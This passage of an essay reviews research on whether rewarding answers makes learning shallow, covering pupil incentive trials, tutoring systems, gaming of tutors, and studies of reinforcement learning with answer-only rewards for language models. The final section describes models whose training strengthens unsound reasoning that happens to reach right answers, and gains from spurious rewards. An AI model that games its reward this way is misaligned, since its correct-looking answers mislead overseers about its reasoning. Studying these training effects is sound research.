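Wagner and Riener interpret the loss as crowding out, and cognitive evaluation theory would predict the benefit of choice, since a reward that pupils choose should feel less controlling. But Wagner and Riener measured scores while the reward was still on offer, so the result doesn't show that pupils lost interest afterwards, and a multiple-choice test is a poor measure of how well they understood the maths. The pattern also varies between countries. In a Swedish experiment they describe, non-financial rewards worked best for pupils in the middle of the ability range and seemed to crowd out motivation among the weakest. When the economist Roland Fryer paid pupils in American cities for schoolwork, he found little loss of intrinsic motivation.

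Rewards might also reduce depth less directly, if people who work for a reward do more work but worse work. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, examined this with data on about 212,000 people from schools, workplaces and physical activities. People with more intrinsic motivation tended to perform better, whether or not they had an incentive. Intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of performance better than incentives did, while incentives were the better predictor of quantity. Intrinsic motivation mattered less when incentives depended directly on performance.

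This is probably the best support for the idea that rewards increase quantity but lower quality, though it doesn't show that they do. Incentives can predict quantity better without lowering quality, and Cerasoli and colleagues stress that incentives and intrinsic motivation can coexist. Quality also covers more than understanding. A neat, accurate page of fractions is good work even if the pupil followed a rule without understanding it.

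Interest is in turn linked to understanding. Schiefele and Schreyer (1994), in *Intrinsische Lernmotivation und Lernen*, pooled studies of motivation to learn and found that intrinsic motivation correlated with deep learning but not with superficial learning. Its correlation with grades and achievement tests was positive but small, so a teacher who judged only by grades would see little of any benefit from interest. These are correlations, though, and understanding a subject may well make it more interesting.

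### Marks, threats and deep reading

The Swedish research on surface and deep reading tests more directly whether pressure to perform makes learning shallow. In 1977 Anders Fransson asked 81 students to read an article about the examination system in a university's education department. Some were first-year students in that department, who had good reason to care about the system, and the others were sociology students, who didn't. According to Marton and Säljö, he told half of each group that they would have to give an oral report on camera, with the video equipment in plain view. The others expected only to write down what they remembered, which is all that either half was eventually asked to do.

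The experiment didn't work as planned. Some education students found the article dull, and some sociology students found it interesting. Some students didn't mind the camera, while others became very nervous just about having to write. The condition Fransson assigned mattered less than how the students said they felt. In the relaxed condition, every student who was interested and not anxious read deeply. Every student who felt threatened, anxious and uninterested read for the surface.

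This striking pattern is not an experimental result, because Fransson could choose which students faced a camera but not which ones felt anxious. Students who habitually read for the surface may have felt more anxious because they knew they would struggle to remember the text. Marton and Säljö acknowledge a similar circularity with interest, since a lack of interest leads to surface reading, but it is hard to become interested in a text without paying attention to what it is about.

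Fransson also found that trying to meet the expected demands of the test encouraged surface reading. But students who adapted to the test and were also very interested and not anxious mostly read deeply, and they recalled the facts well too. So aiming at a test doesn't necessarily make a student's reading shallow. His experiment also used a threat of public embarrassment rather than a reward for a right answer.

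A study by Säljö (1975) varied the questions instead of the pressure. Forty university students read several chapters of a textbook and answered questions after each one. One group always got questions about details, such as names, percentages and lists of causes. The other group had to explain how the conclusions followed and say whether the reasoning was sound. By the last chapter, students in the first group had largely switched to memorising, but only about half of the second group had responded by looking for the argument. It seems easier to make reading shallow than to make it deep. The content of the questions made it shallow here, since both groups expected questions and neither earned more than the other for answering them.

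The students' own ideas about learning may matter more than either. Van Rossum and Schenk (1984), whose results Marton and Säljö reproduce, asked 69 students what learning meant to them and then gave them a text to read. Of the 29 who described learning as gaining more knowledge or memorising, 25 took a surface approach, while 23 of the 25 who described it as finding meaning or understanding reality took a deep one. If students have such different ideas about learning, the same mark can encourage different kinds of study. Memorising isn't always a sign of shallow learning, though. High-school students in Hong Kong told researchers that they tried to understand the material first and then memorised what they had understood.

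### Experiments on grades and goals

One experiment, *Autonomy in Children's Learning* (Grolnick and Ryan, 1987), did combine a grade with a measure of understanding. It had 91 fifth-graders read a text. Some were told to expect a test and a grade, some were told they would answer questions without any pressure or grade, and the rest were simply asked to read. Both groups that expected questions remembered more facts than the children who just read. But the children who expected a grade understood the ideas less well than either other group, and they also forgot more of the facts over the following week or so.

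This experiment is about the closest the research comes to showing that rewards for results make learning shallow. The grade didn't reduce how many facts the children could recall at the time, but it did reduce their understanding. Still, the experiment involved only one text and one sitting. The instructions for the graded group also put more pressure on the children, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a reward for results from the effect of feeling judged.

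In *Motivational Influences on Cognition*, Graham and Golan (1991) tried to change students' goals without offering any reward. They encouraged some fifth- and sixth-graders to focus on mastering a task and others to focus on how their ability compared with other children's. The children answered questions about either the superficial features of words or their meaning, then took a surprise memory test. Children who were thinking about their ability remembered fewer of the words whose meaning they had considered, but their goal made no difference to how many of the other words they remembered. The loss appeared only where deeper processing could have helped, although remembering words is not the same as understanding an idea.

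*Effects of Task- and Ego-Achievement Goals on Information Seeking During Task Engagement* (Butler, 1993) suggests that a performance goal can hold learning back over time by changing what students want to know after getting something wrong. Across two studies, 188 college students worked on problems, aiming either to master the task or to show their ability. After each problem, they could ask for the best solutions, their own score, a comparison with others, or nothing. Students with a mastery goal asked for the best solutions more often, and students who did so went on to perform better. Students who wanted to show their ability asked more often for comparisons on the early problems, when seeing good solutions might have helped them most.

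Performance goals can also help. Murayama and Elliot (2011), in *Achievement Motivation and Memory*, gave students one of the two goals and then tested their memory of what they had seen. They counted how often students vividly remembered seeing an item, rather than just finding it familiar. Students with the performance goal had more vivid memories on an immediate test, but students with the mastery goal had more on a delayed test. Overall recognition was the same under both goals. A school's conclusion about which goal is better might therefore depend on whether it tests pupils straight after each lesson or later.

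Students with stronger performance goals get slightly better or slightly worse grades, depending on what "performance goal" means. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Achievement Goal Measures* (Hulleman, Schrager and colleagues, 2010) combined 243 correlational studies with about 91,000 participants. When the questionnaires were mostly about wanting to do better than others, students with stronger performance goals got slightly better results (a correlation of 0.14). When they were mostly about wanting to look clever or impress people, those students got slightly worse results (−0.14). Each correlation accounts for only about 2% of the variation in results, and the studies observed students' goals without changing them.

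Together, the experiments moderately support the claim that worrying about how one's ability looks can make learning shallower. They give less support to the claim that wanting a good result does. The two often occur together in a classroom, where a mark is also a public judgement of the pupil.

### Solving 1,500 physics problems

The claim about practice needs no assumptions about motives. A student can calculate that a ball thrown upwards at 10 metres per second rises about 5 metres, using the formula

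$$h = \frac{v^2}{2g} \approx \frac{10^2}{2 \times 10} = 5$$

while believing that the force of the throw is still pushing the ball upwards after it has left the hand. In fact, if we ignore the air, the only force on the ball is gravity. The mistaken belief doesn't enter the calculation, so the student gets full marks. A question asking for a drawing of the forces on the ball would expose it.

Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, looked for this pattern among students in South Korea. By their own estimates, the students had solved between 300 and 2,900 textbook problems, averaging about 1,500. They had little trouble with the formulas and mathematics, but they still had many of the well-known misconceptions about basic mechanics. There was little correlation between how many problems they had solved and how well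 they understood the concepts.

Of all the evidence on the classroom lesson, this comes closest to what happens when a model trains on a huge number of similar questions. It also measured understanding separately from skill at solving problems, which most of the research on rewards did not. But it wasn't an experiment, and the lack of a correlation is less informative than it looks. Students are unlikely to remember exactly how many problems they have solved, and random errors in their estimates would hide part of any real relationship. If the true correlation were 0.5, half the variation in the estimates were error, and the test of understanding were perfectly accurate, the expected correlation would be

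$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.35$$

Students who found physics confusing may have done extra problems to catch up, which would hide a benefit of practice. Since every student had solved at least 300 problems, the study can't show what students learned from the first 300.

Error in the estimates can't explain why students who had solved so many problems still had basic misconceptions. Kim and Pak conclude that traditional problem solving has a limited effect on conceptual understanding. The evidence supports that, but it doesn't show that marking only the answers was to blame. Marking the working would not reveal the mistaken idea about the ball either, since every line of that calculation is correct. The choice of problems is the more likely cause, which fits the view that the measure matters more than whether the reward is for the answer or the working.

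### An experiment that could settle it

No study described here varies rewards for right answers over a long period, keeps everything else the same and then tests understanding. Such a study would give all pupils the same lessons and tell them which of their answers were right, but only a randomly chosen half would earn a reward for each right answer. Any difference between the halves would then come from the reward and not from the feedback. Within each half, some pupils would practise on problems that a routine could solve, and the others on problems varied enough that the routine would fail. Some weeks after the rewards stopped, all the pupils would take an unannounced transfer test, and researchers would record how much maths they chose to do in their free time.

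If the rewarded pupils did worse on the transfer test after both kinds of practice, the reward itself would be making their learning shallow. If they did worse only after the routine problems, the cause would be what the reward measured. If they lost interest but did just as well on the test, the reward would have crowded out their interest, but that would not explain shallow learning.

The study would have to be large. Suppose the reward lowered transfer scores by 0.2σ after routine practice and not at all after varied practice. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each of the four groups would need about

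$$\frac{4\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.2^2} = 784$$

pupils, or roughly 3,100 altogether, and more if the researchers assigned whole classes instead of individual pupils. That is about one and a half times as many as Wagner and Riener tested. The harder requirement is probably time, since pupils would need at least a term with the reward for it to change how they study.

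## What happens when schools reward the steps instead

Economists who study schools distinguish *outputs*, such as test scores, from *inputs*, the things pupils do to learn, such as reading a book or finishing a set of exercises. An input is much bigger than a line of working, so a reward for inputs is a process reward only in a loose sense. But several economists have tried such rewards, sometimes alongside rewards for test scores, and their experiments are closer than the research on prizes and grades to the choice developers face between rewarding outcomes and rewarding process.

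### Paying for practice or paying for the test

*Incentives for Effort or Outputs?* (Hirshleifer, 2021) compared the two kinds of reward directly in 45 classrooms in Mumbai and Pune. Children in grades four to six used tablets to work through maths modules, each on a single topic such as multiplying two-digit numbers. The software immediately showed them whether an answer was right, and offered the full working for any question they got wrong. To master a module, a child had to get eight of the last ten questions right at the first attempt.

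Each unit had several modules, took about six weeks and ended with two tests a few days apart. Some classes earned points for progress towards mastering the modules, some earned points for right answers on the first test, and the rest earned nothing. Nobody earned points for the second test, so Hirshleifer could use it to measure what the children had learned. Each kind of reward was worth up to about 200 rupees per unit in a virtual shop, where prices ran from 1 rupee for an eraser to 155 for a chess set.

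| Difference from classes that earned nothing | Points for practice | Points for the first test |
|---|---|---|
| Progress through the modules | +0.52σ | +0.01σ |
| First test | +0.52σ | +0.37σ |
| Second test | +0.58σ | +0.24σ |

The +0.24σ is not statistically significant in most of Hirshleifer's analyses, but the gap between the two reward groups on the second test is significant. The children who earned points for practice also did at least as well on the first test as the children who earned points for that test, although this smaller gap could be due to chance. Raising one child's score by 0.1σ was also cheaper with practice rewards, at about $0.32 compared with $0.60 for test rewards.

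The children in the test group knew about their reward from the start of the unit and could have raised their scores by practising harder. Yet they got no further with the modules than the children who earned nothing. Hirshleifer suggests that children may not know how practice raises their scores, or may put off the work because the reward is weeks away. In a test before the experiment, about 16% of the children showed *present bias*, meaning that a week's wait for a reward put them off more if it started now than if it started next week. These children gained an extra 0.28σ from the reward for practice. The others also gained a lot from it, so present bias explains only part of the result.

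The reward for practice also came more often, and a running total on the screen went up as the children worked. Some of its advantage may therefore come from timing. If so, paying for small, frequent tests might work nearly as well.

More importantly, the reward for practice was a reward for right answers, because the software checked only the child's answer to each question, not how the child reached it. Practice was a step towards the test, but within each question the reward was for the outcome. The second test also drew its questions from the same pools as the modules, so it didn't test transfer, and a child who had learned long multiplication as a routine could do well on it. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding practice helps children learn what they practise, but it doesn't show whether teachers should mark the answer or the working. The finding about practice may hold only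 for children ready for work at their grade level, because teachers often left the others out of the tests.

### Books, test scores and grades

Much larger trials in the United States had less encouraging results. Roland Fryer's *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (2011) describes experiments in 203 schools with about 27,000 pupils. In each city, Fryer randomly chose about half of the schools to offer pupils money. Second-graders in Dallas earned $2 for each book they read if they passed a short quiz on it. Pupils in New York and Chicago earned money for results. The table shows the effects on separate tests for which pupils were not paid.

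| City and grade | What earned money | Reading | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2nd | Reading books | +0.01σ | +0.08σ |
| New York, 4th | Scores on ten tests | −0.03σ | +0.06σ |
| New York, 7th | Scores on ten tests | 0.00σ | −0.03σ |
| Chicago, 9th | Course grades | −0.01σ | −0.01σ |

None of these effects is statistically significant. Even on the final maths test that they were paid for, New York's seventh-graders scored 0.12σ lower than pupils in the other schools. Fryer designed the trials to detect effects of 0.15σ or more, so they could have missed smaller benefits. A small benefit might justify the modest cost.

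The Dallas average combines two groups with different results. Pupils who took the reading test in English gained 0.173σ. Pupils in bilingual classes, who took a Spanish test, scored 0.118σ lower than similar pupils in other schools, although that difference could be due to chance. Fryer tentatively suggests that the bilingual pupils, who read 6.4 of their 15.3 books in English, lost some of their academic Spanish. The size of the payments doesn't explain why Dallas did better, because a pupil whose achievement rose by 0.25σ would have earned about $14 there and about $32 in Chicago.

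The payments also did little to reduce pupils' interest in the work. Across the three cities, scores on a questionnaire about how much pupils enjoyed it fell by only 0.017 standard deviations on average. Fryer adds that this may be a weak test, because the payments had so little effect on anything else.

In his 2010 working paper of the same title, which covered 261 schools in four cities, Fryer made the much bolder claim that rewarding pupils for inputs raises achievement but rewarding them for outputs does not. He put the gain in reading comprehension in Dallas at 0.18σ, close to the later figure for pupils who took the English test. The paper also included Washington, DC, where pupils earned money for things like attending, behaving well and handing in homework. Reading scores there rose by 0.15σ, which was only marginally significant, and maths scores by 0.11σ, which was not significant.

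In the published article, Fryer leaves out Washington and gives the average for all the Dallas pupils before splitting them by language. He still suggests that rewards may work better for well-chosen inputs, but now calls this speculation. That caution seems right. He randomised schools within each city, which allows a fair test of each scheme, but the schemes are hard to compare with each other because they differed in the pupils' ages and the subjects as well as in what earned the money.

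In New York, researchers followed twelve pupils and their families and observed ten classrooms. The pupils loved the scheme. When one school asked its pupils to propose a new school law, they voted almost unanimously to take the paid tests every day. But when the researchers asked pupils how they could earn more on the next test, they talked about reading the questions more carefully or checking that they had entered their answers correctly. Nobody mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher for help.

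Rewarding pupils for results may fail because they have to work out for themselves how to improve them. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful methods without the model having to work this out.

### More maths and less reading

Paying for an input can also draw effort away from other work. Fryer, Devi and Holden (2012), in *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education*, studied 50 schools in Houston, half of which offered fifth-graders $2 for each maths objective they mastered. Pupils practised on worksheets, then had to pass a computer test on the objective alone at school. Parents also earned $2 per objective, and teachers could earn bonuses based on test scores.

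Pupils in these schools mastered 1.09σ more objectives than other pupils. On the state tests, they scored 0.081σ higher in maths and 0.084σ lower in reading. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of jobs with several parts would predict this if maths and reading compete for a pupil's effort. But the averages again combine two very different groups.

| Effect of the scheme | Higher-achieving pupils | Lower-achieving pupils |
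|---|---|---|
| Maths objectives mastered | +1.66σ | +0.69σ |
| Maths test | +0.23σ | About 0 |
| Reading test | About 0 | −0.17σ |
| Maths test a year after the payments ended | Still ahead | −0.22σ |
| Reading test a year after the payments ended | About 0 | −0.17σ |

The lower-achieving pupils did much more of the work they were paid for, but they made no detectable gain on the state maths test and fell behind in reading. The losses may have lasted because the payments crowded out intrinsic motivation, but a survey found little change in it. Fryer and colleagues think the pupils drew a discouraging conclusion about their own ability.

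In their model, a pupil doesn't know how much her effort achieves and estimates it from her results. Let $u$ be the variance of her initial estimate, which is large if she is unsure of it, and let $v$ be the variance of the luck in her results. If she puts in one unit of effort, then

$$\text{new estimate} = \frac{v}{u+v} \times \text{old estimate} + \frac{u}{u+v} \times \text{result}$$

Suppose she expects a term of extra practice to raise her score by 10 points, but it rises by only 2. If $u$ and $v$ are equal, her new estimate is 6 points, and she has less reason to practise next year. Without the payments, she might never have tried hard enough to find out. Fryer and colleagues offer weak evidence for this account. They show that pupils who did worse on the maths test than expected from their practice also did worse the following year, but those pupils may simply have been weaker at maths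 than their practice suggested.

Fryer and colleagues report that both maths and reading scores rose in Washington, where pupils could earn money for several inputs. A school that pays for several inputs gives pupils less reason to neglect one subject for another. But Houston also paid parents and teachers, so we can't attribute the difference between the cities to the number of inputs alone.

### Correcting the steps without a prize

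Marking a pupil's working awards credit and also shows her where she went wrong. That feedback could help her whether or not she earns anything. The best evidence on this comes from tutoring software, which schools normally use without prizes.

VanLehn (2012) describes *answer-based* systems, in which a pupil solves a problem on paper and enters only the answer. On the algebra problem whose answer is 14, a pupil who expands $2(3x-7)$ as $6x+14$ gets −14 and learns only that her answer is wrong. In a *step-based* system, she enters each equation, so the program can respond to the sign error as soon as she makes it. Some systems also include questions about the reasoning behind each step.

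Answer-based tutoring raised scores by 0.31σ compared with no tutoring, and step-based tutoring raised them by 0.76σ, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, a course page that gives the figures from VanLehn's 2011 review. The first gain would move an average pupil to about the 62nd percentile and the second to about the 78th. Human tutors raised scores by 0.79σ. In *Now that ITS [intelligent tutoring systems] are as effective as human tutors*, VanLehn (2011) uses these results to argue against a common belief that tutoring keeps improving as the tutor responds to ever smaller pieces of the work. The gains levelled off once the tutor responded to each step, and systems that asked about the reasoning behind a step did no better.

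VanLehn and colleagues later compared the two kinds of system directly in university classes. Students who used a step-based tutor for turning word problems into equations did 0.84 standard deviations better than students who used an answer-based one. The step-based tutor also broke each problem down one mathematical relationship at a time, so part of the gap may come from that teaching method rather than from more frequent correction.

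*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, 2013) pooled 26 reports on school mathematics and found a much smaller average benefit of 0.01σ to 0.09σ, mostly compared with ordinary lessons. The benefit was smaller for low achievers and when schools used the software for a full year or more.

The disagreement is probably due in part to different comparison groups, since an ordinary teacher already corrects some of a class's working. The choice of test matters too. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), a review of 50 evaluations, found a median gain of 0.66σ, but the size of the gain depended heavily on whether researchers used a locally developed test or a standardised one. In one evaluation that Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper describe, pupils who learned algebra with a tutor scored 0.22σ above their classmates but only 0.02σ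 above them on the state test. These reviews cast doubt on how much step-based tutors improve on ordinary teaching. They don't establish whether correcting steps works better than correcting answers, because they mostly compared the tutors with lessons.

If correcting steps helps by itself, an experiment that introduces a reward for steps along with new feedback on them may overstate the reward's effect. Hirshleifer avoided this problem because every class used the same software and got the same corrections. In Dallas, the payments came with a computerised reading programme, and Fryer warns that any benefit from the programme would make the payments look more effective than they were.

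### Answering a deep reader's questions

The Swedish researchers who first described surface and deep reading noticed that deep readers ask themselves questions, such as how the parts of a text fit together. They then tried to produce deep reading by asking students to go through the same steps. Marton and Säljö describe a 1976 experiment in which Marton had thirty students read the opening chapter of a political science textbook from their own course. A randomly chosen half had to stop after each of the chapter's five sections, divide the section into parts, sum up each part in a sentence or two and explain how the parts were related, while the others just read.

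| Average score for remembering the chapter | Answered the questions | Just read |
|---|---|---|
| Straight afterwards | 34.5 | 45.7 |
| More than two months later | 21.0 | 30.2 |

The students who answered a deep reader's questions did much worse. The first gap is about 1.3σ, which is very large for an experiment in education, and both gaps are statistically significant despite the small number of students. The tests measured how much the students knew about the chapter rather than how well they understood its argument. The interruptions may have done some of the harm, but the way the students read suggests another cause. They knew which questions were coming, so they searched each section for just enough to name its parts and say something about each. Answering the questions became their goal, although Marton had meant the questions to help them understand the chapter.

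Marton and Säljö call it *technification* when students use a mechanical routine to meet a demand for signs of understanding. A deep reader can usually summarise a text because she has tried to work out what its author is arguing. Asking another student for a summary doesn't give that student the same aim. If the request is predictable, the student can learn to produce the summary with much less effort.

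In the 1975 experiment, Säljö tried to make the demands harder to predict. Students in the group meant to read deeply knew what kind of questions to expect after each chapter but not the exact questions. About half of them still didn't look for the argument and focused instead on another part of the task, which was to recall the text and summarise it briefly. They learned to write the summaries but could not show that they had understood the last chapter when Säljö tested them on it.

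Neither experiment offered students a prize or a mark for these answers, but having to give them was enough to make some students imitate deep reading. Technification seems to require a demand that students can foresee and meet without understanding, but it doesn't require a strong incentive.

A whole course can look well taught and still leave pupils with a poor grasp of the subject. *When Good Teaching Leads to Bad Results* (Schoenfeld, 1988) describes a tenth-grade geometry class in which almost everything went as intended. According to a column from the Shanker Institute (1990), Schoenfeld observed the class for an entire school year and concluded that it encouraged practices and attitudes that gave pupils the wrong idea of mathematics and might prevent them from understanding it. Schoenfeld studied only one class and had no comparison group, so the study can't show how common the problem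 is. But an inspector who rewarded teachers for how good their lessons looked would probably have rewarded this teacher.

### Getting past a step-by-step tutor

Step-based tutors need a rule for when a pupil has completed a step, and some pupils exploit that rule. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues watched 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 use a tutor to learn how to draw scatterplots. Some pupils asked for hint after hint until the tutor gave them the answer. Others typed numbers in order (1, 2, 3, 4) until the tutor accepted one. Either way, every step ended with a correct answer, so the tutor moved them on.

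The researchers call this *gaming the system*. They saw 24% of the pupils do it at least once, although it took up only about 3% of the time. Chatting about other things took up 11% of the time but had no significant link with test scores, while pupils who gamed more scored clearly lower. The eight pupils who gamed most averaged 44% on the final test. Another 24 pupils, who had known just as little at the start but never gamed, averaged 68%. With so few frequent gamers, this difference is only marginally significant. The researchers also didn't assign pupils to game, so those who did may have been struggling for other reasons.

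*Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?* (Baker, Roll and colleagues, 2005) studied 102 pupils and found no connection between gaming the tutor and caring about performance rather than learning. The pupils with performance goals worked slowly, made fewer errors and learned as much as the others. The pupils whose gaming went with poor learning tended to dislike computers and the tutor, though the correlations were only about −0.2. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* similarly links gaming to frustration more than to a general lack of engagement.

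Earlier work by the same group had also found that some pupils who gamed still learned. Human observers could not tell them from the pupils who gamed and didn't learn, but a program trained on records of the pupils' actions could. Those who didn't learn tended to game on the hardest steps, where they presumably most needed the practice.

### Steps that are hard to fake

Asking for steps seems to have worked best where pupils could hardly produce them without learning something. In Hirshleifer's classrooms, children had to type their own answers to questions that the software drew at random from large pools. A child who got a question wrong could study the worked answer, but only a right answer at the first attempt counted towards mastery. If a child can solve three questions in ten and each question is independent of the others, the chance of getting at least eight right in a given set of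 ten is

$$\sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.3^k\, 0.7^{10-k} \approx 0.0016$$

or about one in 600. For a child who can solve eight in ten, it is about 68%. Baker and colleagues' pupils, by contrast, could complete a step by asking for the answer, and Marton's students could write an acceptable summary without following the argument. This supports the view that the measure matters more than where the reward is attached.

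The Houston results complicate this explanation. Lower-achieving pupils there had to pass a test on each objective by themselves, and they passed many more of these tests without doing any better on the state maths test. Making a step hard to fake may ensure that pupils learn it, but not that they can use it elsewhere. The explanation also relies on comparing experiments that differed in country, subject and learners' ages, because none of them varied only how easy the steps were to fake.

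A trial could do this with algebra software. All the pupils would enter their working line by line, and the program would correct every line in the same way for everybody. The only difference would be what earned points:

| Group | What earns points |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | A right final answer |
| 3 | Each correct line, even if the pupil got it from a hint |
| 4 | Each correct line that the pupil wrote without a hint |

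To rule out effects of the timing and size of the rewards, the three rewarded groups would earn about the same number of points on average and receive them on the same days. Some weeks after the points stopped, all the pupils would take a transfer test, in which they might write equations for unfamiliar stories or find the mistake in someone else's solution.

If pupils who earned points for lines of working did better than pupils who earned them for answers, both with and without hints, then rewarding the steps would itself have helped. If they did better only when they had to write the lines without hints, the quality of the measure would be the more likely reason. If they did better in neither case, the advantage of step-based tutors would seem to come from correction, which pupils can get without being rewarded for steps.

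By the same statistical standards as the trial of routine and varied practice, this one would need half as many pupils per group to detect a difference of 0.2σ, because each comparison involves two groups instead of four. That is 392 per group, or 1,568 in all. Assigning whole classes to groups would require far more pupils, because classmates tend to get similar scores. With 39 pupils to a class and a tenth of the variation in scores lying between classes, each group would need $1 + 38 \times 0.1 = 4.8$ times as many pupils, which is about 1,880 pupils or 49 classes. Using software to give classmates different rewards could keep the trial small, but Fryer avoided this in the American trials because it was politically sensitive to pay only some pupils in a grade, and because teachers might have found their own ways to reward the pupils who got nothing.

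## Do models rewarded only for answers learn the concept?

Researchers can train identical copies of a model with different rewards, which they can't do with pupils. They still have to decide what would count as learning the concept, because a model that gives right answers might write unsound steps, write sound steps that don't affect its answer, or reason well only until the problem is reworded.

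### Sound steps behind right answers

The main dispute about sound steps concerns a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the easier one in 30% of its attempts and the harder one in 2%. After training, it solves the easier one in 90% of its attempts and never solves the harder one.

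| Attempts at each problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training has nearly tripled the score on a single attempt, but with ten attempts the untrained model does better.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Models rewarded only for answers solved more problems than their starting models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had, without adding anything fundamentally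 new. Training a model on traces written by a stronger model did expand the range of problems it could solve.

A model given many attempts can reach a right answer by luck. Answers to the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing blindly would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the traces behind right answers to the hardest problems that each model could solve. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. Luck also can't easily explain the pattern in programming, because a program has to pass every test.

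Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a different conclusion by counting an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were right. A smaller model judged each trace several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained model did better than its starting model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 exam took place after the starting model's training data ended. The advantage was much less clear on two easier collections, and there was none on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

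The evidence on both sides is thin. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a gap of ten percentage points is three problems. Yue and colleagues checked only a few problems by hand. Wen and colleagues relied on a judge that sometimes contradicted itself, although they checked some of its hardest decisions by hand.

Wen and colleagues also prove that answer rewards favour sound reasoning on average, provided that sound traces reach the right answer more often than unsound ones. This is the earlier condition for strengthening a habit, with sound reasoning as the habit. Suppose 30% of the traces are sound, and that sound traces give the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 20%. The group succeeds 41% of the time, and the average advantages are

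$$\frac{0.9 - 0.41}{0.492} \approx +1.00 \quad \text{(sound)} \qquad \frac{0.2 - 0.41}{0.492} \approx -0.43 \quad \text{(unsound)}$$

An unsound trace that reaches the right answer still gets +1.20, and training strengthens any unsound method that works more than 41% of the time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can fail and that training may then reinforce wrong reasoning.

Rewarding only answers also does less to improve reasoning as training goes on. In Wen and colleagues' own training run, the model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning. These flaws probably remain because the model learns nothing from a question once every attempt gets it right.

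### Training at the edge of a model's ability

Both teams used Qwen's models, and outsiders don't know exactly what those models were trained on before the rewards began. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch. These models had only 100 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic stories.

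A simple story might be "The zoo has 3 lions and twice as many elephants. How many animals is that?" Solving it takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The researchers first trained the models to predict stories and solutions with two to ten operations, then used GRPO on about 200,000 harder or easier stories. Because a program had generated the stories, another program could check each step. An attempt counted as correct only if the model calculated every required quantity correctly, from the right earlier quantities, and gave the right answer.

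On stories with two to ten operations, answer rewards improved the score on a single attempt but never the score on 128 attempts. This matches Yue and colleagues' finding. On harder stories the result depended on which problems the model had practised:

| Operations in the practice stories | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7–10 | Reward levelled off, with little new learning |
| 11–14 | The model solved more problems in 128 attempts, including stories with 15–20 operations |
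| 17–20 | Reward levelled off, with little new learning |

Zhang and colleagues call stories with 11 to 14 operations the model's *edge of competence*. The starting model usually failed on them but sometimes succeeded within 128 attempts. Training on these stories raised the share of problems it could solve in 128 attempts by as much as 42 percentage points. On much easier or much harder problems, the attempts in a group tend to all succeed or all fail, which leaves the model little to learn from.

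This could reconcile the two sides. Yue and colleagues may have found little new ability because they tested kinds of problems that the starting models had already seen often. Zhang and colleagues' models gained new abilities on problems that were new but still within reach. How much they gained also depended on earlier training. When a fifth of the stories in that training came from the harder end of the range, answer rewards later added more than 22 points on stories with 15 to 20 operations. The rewards added less when half the stories were that hard, because the starting model was already better.

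Zhang and colleagues got better results by using part of the same computing budget for *mid-training*, in which the model predicts worked solutions to stories at the edge of its competence before the rewards begin. This combination beat rewards alone by 10.8% on the hardest stories. When the model had a single attempt at each story, using mostly mid-training worked best for stories with 11 to 14 operations, and using mostly rewards worked best for longer ones.

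The researchers then compared rewards for answers with rewards that also depended on the steps. The step reward was the share of required steps that the solution got right, and they blended it with the answer reward in different proportions. The best blend weighted the answer at 0.2 and the steps at 0.8. A stricter version, which rewarded a right answer only if every step was right, also did well. Adding step checks raised single-attempt scores by 4% to 5% on stories with 15 to 20 operations. The models also made fewer structural errors, meaning mistakes in how the steps fitted together.

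This supports rewarding steps, but the test favoured models trained that way. Zhang and colleagues counted an attempt as correct only if all its steps were right, which is what models rewarded for steps were trained to do. A model rewarded for answers could have reached as many right answers and still scored lower. The program that marked the steps also had a complete solution to compare them with, which developers rarely have outside invented problems.

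### Gains from random rewards

Even a large improvement doesn't show that the reward taught the model anything. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, with several rewards that contained little or no useful information. The first version of the paper, *Spurious Rewards*, includes these gains on MATH-500, the 500 test problems that Lightman and colleagues also used:

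| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| An incorrect answer chosen as the label | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

The revised abstract gives the 29.1 figure and repeats the figure for chance. These rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo.

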